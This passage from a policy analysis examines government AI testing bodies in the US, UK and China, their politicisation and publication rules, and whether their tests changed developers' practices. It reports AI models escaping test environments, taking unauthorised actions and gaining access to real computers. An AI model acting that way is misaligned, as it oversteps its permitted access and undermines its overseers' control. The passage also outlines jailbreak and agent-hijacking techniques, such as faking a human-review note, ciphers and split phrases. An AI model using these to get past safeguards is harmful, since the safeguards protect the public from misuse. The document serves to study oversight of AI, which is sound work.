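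Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his appointment was always meant to be temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting director.

On 13 August Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick for the reasons for removing Burns and Fall (whom he described, citing press reports, as ousted), deleting the web page and blocking the reports. He also asked how the department would measure the risks of Chinese models while the centre had no permanent director.

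According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the administration planned in October to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters was relaying a story in The Information, which also said that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to co-manage the centre. If so, White House involvement began at about the time of Burns's removal. On 8 November an Associated Press story carried by ABC News cited two unnamed former officials as saying that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre, by then called CAISSI, still had no permanent director.

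### What CAISSI still publishes

In July the centre published a joint assessment with UK AISI, which found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The Associated Press therefore overstated the case when it wrote that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". Khanna cites the assessment himself and makes the narrower complaint, among others, that the centre's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although under Trump's own AI Action Plan it was supposed to study both.

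In October, Scale AI released DualChem, the chemistry benchmark it had built with the centre, as FedScoop reported. In November, NIST published the centre's draft guidance on uplift studies. Since the halt, CAISSI has continued to publish work on methods, along with at least one assessment of a foreign model.

None of these publications is the centre's own assessment of an American company's model. The gap matters because those are the models most Americans use, and because a critical report on a Chinese model doesn't hurt any American company. Testing was not fully open before the halt either. The 40 evaluations completed by May included models that the public didn't yet know about, and neither the results nor the terms of the testing agreements were generally public.

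### Is it bad to be close to the White House?

Critics told the Associated Press that the new arrangement could politicise decisions on matters such as cybersecurity and biological weapons. They fear that officials will alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives this worry some support, saying that the delay and softening of the June order strengthened the view that technology executives have great influence over White House policy.

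Political pressure could also make the centre too harsh. The administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, so staff might feel pressure to find problems at a company that was out of favour. There is no public evidence that anyone has made a CAISI finding harsher or more lenient, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice if someone had.

On the other hand, a centre closer to the president could gain prominence and perhaps money. A White House official told The Information that the centre's leaders were moved because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Events in June suggest that the centre's distance from the president was a disadvantage. According to Transformer, the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government took it off the market, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities. Yet the centre's tests seem to have had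 little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among senior officials, advisers and business leaders.

A testing body can work closely with a country's leader and still publish. Jade Leung is both the prime minister's AI adviser and chief technology officer of UK AISI, which publishes its findings. The greater concern in Washington is how much influence Cairncross's office has gained. He helped order the halt to public reports, his office reportedly asked American companies to keep new models from British testers, and he is now due to oversee some of CAISSI's senior staff. The White House can get the centre's findings early without also deciding whether they are shared with anyone else.

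More money has yet to follow, and the administration's request for a larger budget came months before it planned to move the three officials.

### What UK AISI publishes and withholds

UK AISI publishes many of its test results, much of its software and some of its own mistakes, as it did in July, but much of its research stays private. Marta Granados Hernández, a Google-funded policy fellow writing for the think tank CEPA, credits it with evaluating more than 30 frontier models and publishing its methods and findings through Inspect. This overstates the institute's openness, because Inspect is only the software for running tests.

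The article in The Star describes how journalists watched UK AISI's experts use automated prompts to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The journalists agreed not to name the chatbot for safety reasons, so readers learned that a chatbot's safeguards can fail but not which company's had. Withholding the name makes the weakness harder for criminals to find, but it also spares the company public criticism.

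Security is the strongest reason to withhold a finding. An attacker can copy the exact wording that defeats a safeguard, and a criminal can use even a score to choose a model. Commercial confidentiality also matters, because developers would show testers less if the details became public.

Publishing the findings lets other researchers find errors and gives people who run computer networks time to prepare. It also gives the public some evidence that the testers are competent and that nobody has pressured them.

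Much of this conflict is over details that a report can leave out. UK AISI's report on Mythos Preview gave the success rates, the token budget and the limits of the test without providing a guide to hacking. Results of weapons-related tests are harder to publish, since the main result may itself be sensitive. After each model's launch, a testing body could publicly list the weapons-related tests it completed and give a general reason for each result it withholds. The list would reveal selective publication without helping anyone build a weapon.

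### Safeguards for a tester

Several protections are possible, and the existing bodies have few of them.

| Safeguard | What it protects against | Main weakness | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Founding statute** | Ministers changing or closing the body by announcement | They can still replace its leaders or cut its budget | The EU AI Office's powers rest on the AI Act; UK AISI and CAISSI have no statute of their own |
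| **Fixed term for the director** | Dismissal over an unwelcome report | It means little unless the law limits the grounds for dismissal | Apparently neither UK AISI nor CAISSI |
| **Publication rule with a delay for repairs** | Selective or indefinite silence | Officials can stretch the exceptions for secret material | Apparently neither; UK AISI publishes by choice |
| **Funding over several years** | Budget cuts as punishment | A later government can cancel it | Canada set aside five years of money; CAISSI relies mainly on yearly funding |
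| **Outside review** | Errors and hidden bias | Reviewers need access to secret work | UK AISI planned a review by METR after the July incident; EU courts can review the Commission's fines |

Legal protection has limits. A statute requires the United States to have a National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation and whose members serve six-year terms, but Trump reportedly dismissed the entire board in April 2026 (AIP, *The Week of April 27, 2026*, 2026). Congress created the Pentagon's independent weapons testing office in 1983, and *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has ended the office's public reports. The Pentagon says cutting the office will save money, while critics expect costly mistakes.

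A statute still makes interference harder. Lutnick could remake the AI Safety Institute with an announcement, and officials could halt its reports with an unpublished instruction. If a law had required those reports, the officials would have had to break it openly, use an exception or ask Congress to change it. Courts and lawmakers would then have had more definite grounds for challenging them than a newspaper story.

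A publication rule would probably do the most to keep findings public. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often give the maker about 90 days to fix them before publishing. A similar rule for AI could work like this:

1. The testing body sends its findings to the developer, as UK AISI already does.
2. It publishes a summary once the developer has fixed the problem, or after 90 days if that comes sooner.
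3. A named official can extend the delay or remove secret details, but must give written reasons to a parliamentary committee or an independent reviewer.

The delay makes sense for a broken filter, which a developer can repair, but less sense for a finding about what a model can do. If a model is very good at finding flaws in software, the owners of that software have to make the repairs, so they need a warning. A developer also can't recall a model with public weights, so a long delay would mostly keep its users uninformed.

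### The bills in Congress

Two proposals that Transformer described in the summer of 2026 would make the American centre's position more secure. One, the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee considered in late June, would write the centre's existing duties into law and raise its authorised funding to $20 million a year. That figure is a ceiling, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The bill would also order a study of whether the centre needs more powers and whether it should leave NIST, either to join another part of the Commerce Department or to become a separate agency within the department.

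The draft Great American AI Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would go further. It would authorise $100 million, move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license and oversee private auditors. Frontier developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow its recommendations. Nobody had formally introduced the bill by the summer. Most Democrats opposed a provision overriding state AI laws, so the sponsors were trying to pass parts of the bill separately.

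Some lawmakers have also discussed moving the centre to the Department of Energy, State or War, because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting growth can conflict with safety. The Department of Energy has experience in national security and has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. But a department that handles more secrets could publish findings less often.

Legal status and a larger budget would help the centre recruit and make it harder to abolish. But Transformer's account of the two bills mentions neither a fixed term for the director nor a duty to publish. Without both provisions, a future administration could still replace the director within days and halt the reports, even if Congress passed both bills.

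## Do government tests change what developers do?

Government testers have found many faults in AI models, and developers have repaired at least some of them. It is harder to show that the tests changed developers' broader practices. The British and American testing bodies can't order a company to act, and the companies themselves supply most of the evidence about how they responded.

A test could lead to any of these changes:

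- **A repair:** the developer fixes one fault, for example by blocking one wording that gets past a filter.
- **A redesign:** the developer rebuilds a safeguard so that a whole class of attacks stops working.
- **A delayed or restricted release:** the model comes out later, or to fewer customers.
- **A new procedure:** the company changes how it tests, secures or monitors all its models.
- **A new industry practice:** other companies change too, including some whose models no government has tested.

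All of these changes can happen without government testing. Developers employ their own testers, pay outsiders who report flaws (a "bug bounty") and learn from accidents. To credit a government test with a change, someone has to work out what the developer would have done without it.

### Faults found and repaired

The best documented repair concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and uses a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI, the American centre, attacked it in July 2025. The team studied an early version, then probed the released product and found two conventional software flaws. At first the flaws seemed useless to an attacker because OpenAI's other protections blocked their use. CAISI got around those protections by combining the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an agent reads text containing instructions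 and mistakes them for its user's.

The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, it would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites they had logged into. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

OpenAI's own testing had missed this attack, so without CAISI the fix would have come later, if at all. Either another security researcher or a criminal might have found the attack instead.

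UK AISI's work with OpenAI began that May and concerned safeguards against biological misuse. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked again. This produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In some configurations, for instance, harmful text could get in or out without being screened. OpenAI responded to some reports by changing the product, to others by changing how it enforced its rules, and to others by retraining its classifiers, the programs that screen messages for dangerous content.

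It is less clear that these repairs depended on a government. OpenAI also worked with other outside testers and spent more than 5,000 hours on three other campaigns to test its biological safeguards. OpenAI did give UK AISI unusual help by letting it read the safety monitors' reasoning and by switching off the system that bans suspicious accounts. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the faults would have been much harder for an ordinary attacker to find. Those faults are therefore less urgent, but a member of the public would also have been less likely to report them.

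### A safeguard rebuilt

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) provides the best example of a redesign. Both institutes attacked several versions of the company's "constitutional classifiers", which screen conversations with its Claude models. They found that they could bypass the classifiers entirely by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the text. They also hid requests in ciphers and split dangerous phrases into harmless-looking pieces.

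Anthropic patched the false-review trick. It made a larger change in response to one universal jailbreak, which encoded a harmful conversation so that the usual detection methods missed it. Attackers could have evaded a block on that encoding by inventing another, so the company says it "fundamentally" restructured its safeguards to address the underlying weakness.

Anthropic doesn't say what the new design was, which country's testers found the jailbreak, or how much harder an attack became afterwards. The company also benefits from looking cooperative, but it had little to gain from inventing a serious weakness in its own product, so the basic story is believable. The redesign might well have happened anyway, since Anthropic also runs bug bounties. Anthropic says bounties produce many varied reports, while specialist teams are better at finding subtle attacks that require deep technical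 knowledge. If so, the government testers at least made the redesign happen sooner.

### Several claims, two blog posts

Officials on both sides of the Atlantic credit the tests with improving security. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament on 27 March, Narayan (2026) said that UK AISI had identified "a large number" of vulnerabilities that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had addressed before release. The UK government also says the work helps companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions". Narayan's answer gave no figure or examples, so readers can't tell whether the companies addressed nearly all the vulnerabilities or only the easy ones.

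NIST says the companies made concrete security improvements as a result of CAISI's work, and refers readers to their blog posts. *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), refers readers to the same two posts, which OpenAI and Anthropic published on 12 September 2025. The agreement between two companies and two governments is therefore much weaker evidence than four independent accounts would be. OpenAI also reports UK AISI's own judgement that the full system of biological safeguards became substantially stronger while the two organisations worked together.

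Counts of vulnerabilities don't show how much government tests change what developers do, either. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) mentions dozens found during biological tests with OpenAI and Anthropic, and 62,000 found in an exercise with the security company Gray Swan. The second number presumably counts individual successful attacks, many of which exploited the same weakness. A single repair might therefore remove thousands of these "vulnerabilities", or none if attackers can easily get around it.

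The 2025–26 annual report from DSIT, UK AISI's department, would be a natural place to publish better evidence. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite it for the claim that tests before release identified dozens of vulnerabilities. In his summary of the year, DSIT's top official lists the institute's activities: more than 30 models tested, access agreements secured, and a widely used software platform. But the institute's work falls under the outcome "technology you can trust", and the only key indicator for that outcome in the report's overview is the share of adults who say they have encountered potentially harmful content online. That share could change for reasons unrelated to the safeguards on frontier models.

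### From ten minutes to seven hours

A more useful measure is how long an expert needs to break a model's safeguards. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. AISI's testers looked for a universal jailbreak that would make each system answer forbidden questions about biology. They needed 10 minutes for the first system, because a publicly known trick worked. The second took them more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new kind of attack.

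This is real progress, but the evidence comes from only two systems. UK AISI doesn't name them, so they may come from different companies, one of which cared more about safeguards. The report also found large differences between systems released at about the same time, and basic, widely available tricks still got past the safeguards on some of them.

More capable models don't automatically resist attacks better. In a public competition that UK AISI ran with Gray Swan, differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted. UK AISI attributes improvements in resistance mostly to the effort and resources companies put into defences. These include extra layers of protection, such as Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's safety training, and more work on finding and quickly fixing universal jailbreaks. Government testers contributed to the jailbreak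 work and helped improve the classifiers.

Progress was greatest in biology, where UK AISI had worked closely with both companies, as one would expect if the tests helped. But in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also decided, under their own safety policies, that their newest models might help people make biological weapons and needed stronger protection. They would have spent more on biology than on other subjects even without UK AISI. The fortyfold increase is therefore good evidence that safeguards can improve quickly, but it is hard to infer from it how much government testing contributed.

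### Releases with known faults

Companies have also released models without fixing everything the testers found. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published with the model in August 2025, reports that UK AISI found several ways past the model's trained refusals. OpenAI's monitor flagged the results of most of them, but one attack got past every layer of protection, and OpenAI wrote only that it "is being patched". OpenAI argued that anyone developing such an attack would have set off many warnings and eventually lost their account.

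That decision was defensible because UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by the end of 2025, so a rule against releasing a model with a known jailbreak would have stopped all of them. But the decision shows that a serious finding from a government tester did not, by itself, delay a launch.

Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic launched in September 2026, is a more troubling case. The previous version, Mythos 5, had taken most of the unauthorised actions in UK AISI's July incident. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic then ran simulations in which Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful about 30% of the time, down from about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that these figures don't predict real-world behaviour, and it gave the model only to selected American organisations. But it launched Mythos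 5.1 before finishing its review of UK AISI's records of the incident, and without letting the institute test the model first.

It is also hard to tell what caused the drop from 80% to 30%. The British findings, Anthropic's own investigations, and changes Anthropic had already planned for the new version may each have contributed.

### Has a government test ever stopped a release?

There is no public record of a test by UK AISI or CAISI stopping a release. A company might have quietly postponed a launch after a bad result, since neither the company nor the institute would have to announce it. However, both institutes would have good reason to publicize such a success.

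According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private testers and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. None found a universal jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. On 12 June, soon after the launch, the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Anthropic's Mythos 5. The company had to switch both models off for everyone.

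The government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company reviewed a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, known software flaws. It said that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable came back with a new classifier that blocks the jailbreak in more than 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security*). If 1% of attempts still worked and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). So how much the classifier helps depends partly on whether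 Anthropic notices people who keep trying.

This episode changed a product, took it off the market for 18 days and almost certainly would not have happened without the government. But the pressure came from export-control law, and there is no public evidence that a CAISI test result prompted it. Official testing before the launch had not held back the model's release.

In the other American case, less than two weeks later, the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved customers. According to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026), this was the first time it had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The request concerned cybersecurity and came out of talks with two White House offices, but no one has published a test result that justified it.

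Both cases show that companies respond quickly to a government that can punish them, but not that careful measurement guided the decision. A company also can't learn much from a restriction if nobody tells it what result would have been acceptable.

Britain could not have done the same. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British AI policy, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt a release. It also notes that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when the government and a company disagree about a model's safety. UK AISI's successes so far have mostly involved faults that the developer also wanted to fix.

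### Changes after companies' own accidents

Companies also delay releases on their own initiative. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would hold back its newest model for six weeks, perhaps longer. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company had found its misuse classifiers too weak for such a capable model. It also limited its own employees' use of the model while it improved its monitoring.

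Amodei also announced that METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have assessors inside Anthropic, with access similar to an employee's. The company will also experiment with waiting two weeks before it uses a frontier model to train its successors.

Johnson does not attribute any of this to a government test. The delay followed a summer in which models from several companies, including Anthropic, had escaped their test environments and in some cases hacked real systems. Amodei also hoped that the delay would encourage competitors to support a wider slowdown. Government testing may still have had an indirect effect, because CAISI and UK AISI had spent more than a year showing Anthropic how its classifiers could fail. A company that has seen outsiders repeatedly break its filters may later set itself a higher standard, but outsiders cannot trace that influence from the public record.

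The best documented procedural change after a government test is Anthropic's response to the July incident at UK AISI. Ticong reports that the company blamed failures in both security controls and model behaviour, paused some of its external hacking tests and tightened containment and monitoring. The UK AISI incident was not the only cause, however. On 30 July, two days after UK AISI noticed the unusual activity, Anthropic reported three incidents of its own in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computers, and these alone would have forced a review.

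OpenAI made a smaller change that is easier to credit to the testers. It collected the universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found against OpenAI's monitoring systems and used them to test whether later versions had improved. OpenAI could keep using this collection to catch mistakes in new versions after fixing the original flaws.

### From one company to the whole industry

A fault that one developer fixes may remain in every other developer's models. To change the whole industry, testers have to turn individual findings into tools or methods that others adopt.

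In one promising example, Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, on a classifier that detects conversations about building such weapons. Anthropic now uses the classifier on Claude's real conversations. It could hardly have done this as well alone, because much of the knowledge is secret. This would become an industry practice only once other developers built their own versions with the agency, and Anthropic planned to share the method with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, so that they could.

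Beaumont writes that governments, companies and academics around the world use UK AISI's Inspect testing software and its companion tools, but he doesn't say which developers use them or for what. A company may adopt free software because it saves engineers' time, without testing for any additional danger or changing a release decision. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Inspect could become the standard tool for developers as well as governments and auditors, which suggests it isn't yet.

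Several companies have promised to host independent assessors, a promise that Charnock and colleagues discuss and the clearest recent change across these companies. It followed a run of public accidents, and the assessors will come from private organisations. Government testers helped make outside scrutiny normal, but there is no sign that any of their findings led to the promise.

On 12 October 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began a more direct attempt to influence the industry. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out the practices and controls that AISI considers most urgent. It mainly argues that models have improved faster than the methods for managing their risks, and that some risks now appear during development, so a test just before release comes too late for them. AISI wants to work out best practice with developers, and that work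 could later inform formal technical standards.

UK AISI is well placed to advise developers because it has seen weaknesses in several companies' models, while each company mostly knows only its own. It can describe a common mistake without revealing who made it, and developers that never send it a model can still use the advice. It also learned about containment from a bad experience in July.

But the institute says it is not seeking to impose requirements. A developer can therefore accept the advice it already follows and ignore the advice that is expensive. The companies that most need the advice may also be the least interested in it.

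Two months is too short to judge the results. The six companies in the White House accord are due to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027, which will allow an early check. If those standards include a practice that UK AISI proposed and that a company didn't previously follow, the proposals will have had some effect, but general statements of support for best practice would not be enough to show this.

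### China's compulsory tests

China is the clearest example of a country whose regulator tests chatbots and can keep them off the market. Since 15 August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have needed a security assessment if their service could influence public opinion, a category that covers most chatbots. They must also register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

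Official guidance from 2024 sets pass marks. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The company runs these tests first, and then the regulator's local offices question the model themselves and review its training data.

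These tests have delayed releases. Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until the end of August, after receiving approval. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials were testing models from ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and others. An employee of another company said its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons and took months of guessing and adjusting to pass. By the end of 2024, 302 services had registered.

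Government tests have also changed how China's whole AI industry builds its products. Developers there filter their training data, keep long lists of forbidden keywords and train their chatbots to avoid certain political subjects. Few companies would choose to make a chatbot that refuses to discuss well-known events in its country's history, so these changes are easy to attribute to the tests.

The assessment mainly concerns what a chatbot says. The first group of risks in the guidance covers violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, and others include discrimination and breaches of privacy. Under the guidance, companies should also pay attention to dangers such as help with biological weapons or models that copy themselves, but the pass marks don't cover them. Moonshot put its earlier models through the process, yet the safeguards on its Kimi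 K3 let the model attempt cyber attacks.

China's experience is good evidence that developers change their products when a test has a known pass mark and the tester can block a release. It offers little evidence on whether such a system would reduce the risk of catastrophe. A regulator can check an answer about politics by reading it, but can't judge in the same way whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Governments can also use the power to block releases for censorship as easily as for safety, and failing a test without explanation encourages companies to refuse more requests than the rules require. The 5% limit on unnecessary refusals is presumably meant to discourage this.

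### What a convincing study would measure

The pollution trial in Gujarat could measure the effect of independent auditors because it assigned them at random. Nobody has randomly assigned government tests of AI, though a developer and a testing body could.

They could start with 12 kinds of misuse, such as fraud, hacking and help with poisons. The government would test a random half of them for the first month, while the developer worked on all 12 as usual. A separate team, without knowing which half the government had tested, would then measure how many hours an expert needed to break each safeguard. Suppose, with invented figures, that every safeguard took 2 hours to break at the start. After the month, those that the government tested take 8 hours on average and the others take 5. The developer's own work accounts for 3 of the extra hours, and the government's tests for another 3:

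(8 − 2) − (5 − 2) = 3

The government could test the other half before release, so no risk would go unexamined. If a repair for one kind of misuse also strengthened safeguards against the others, the study would understate the benefit of testing. Twelve categories would give only a rough estimate, so several developers would need to take part.

A simpler study would compare lists of faults. The developer and the government would each record everything they had found before sharing results. Suppose the developer found 40 faults, the government found 15, and 6 were on both lists. The government would then have found 9 faults that the developer had missed. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate the size of animal populations. The same method gives an estimated total of about 100 faults here (40 × 15 / 6), of which the two teams together found 49 and missed about 51.

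That estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. In practice both teams would find the easy ones, so the true number of missed faults would probably be higher. Developers also tell government testers about known weaknesses, and to keep the searches independent they would have to wait until both lists were complete.

During the disruption of September 2026, some new models apparently missed British testing for political reasons, which allows a natural comparison. Researchers could check whether outsiders broke these models' safeguards faster than those of earlier models. But the sample is tiny, the new models differ from the earlier ones in many other ways, and American agencies may have tested the new ones instead.

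Researchers need records that are mostly secret for any of these studies. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the US government declined to hand over key documents about its unpublished framework, despite a September agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them.

A testing body could still keep a log that an independent reviewer can inspect. For each fault, the log would record how serious it was, when the developer heard about it, whether the developer already knew, what the developer changed, and whether the model was already on sale. Testers would then repeat the original attack and try close variations, since a repair may stop only the exact wording in the report. They would also run these attacks on the developer's next model and on models from companies that never received the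 report.
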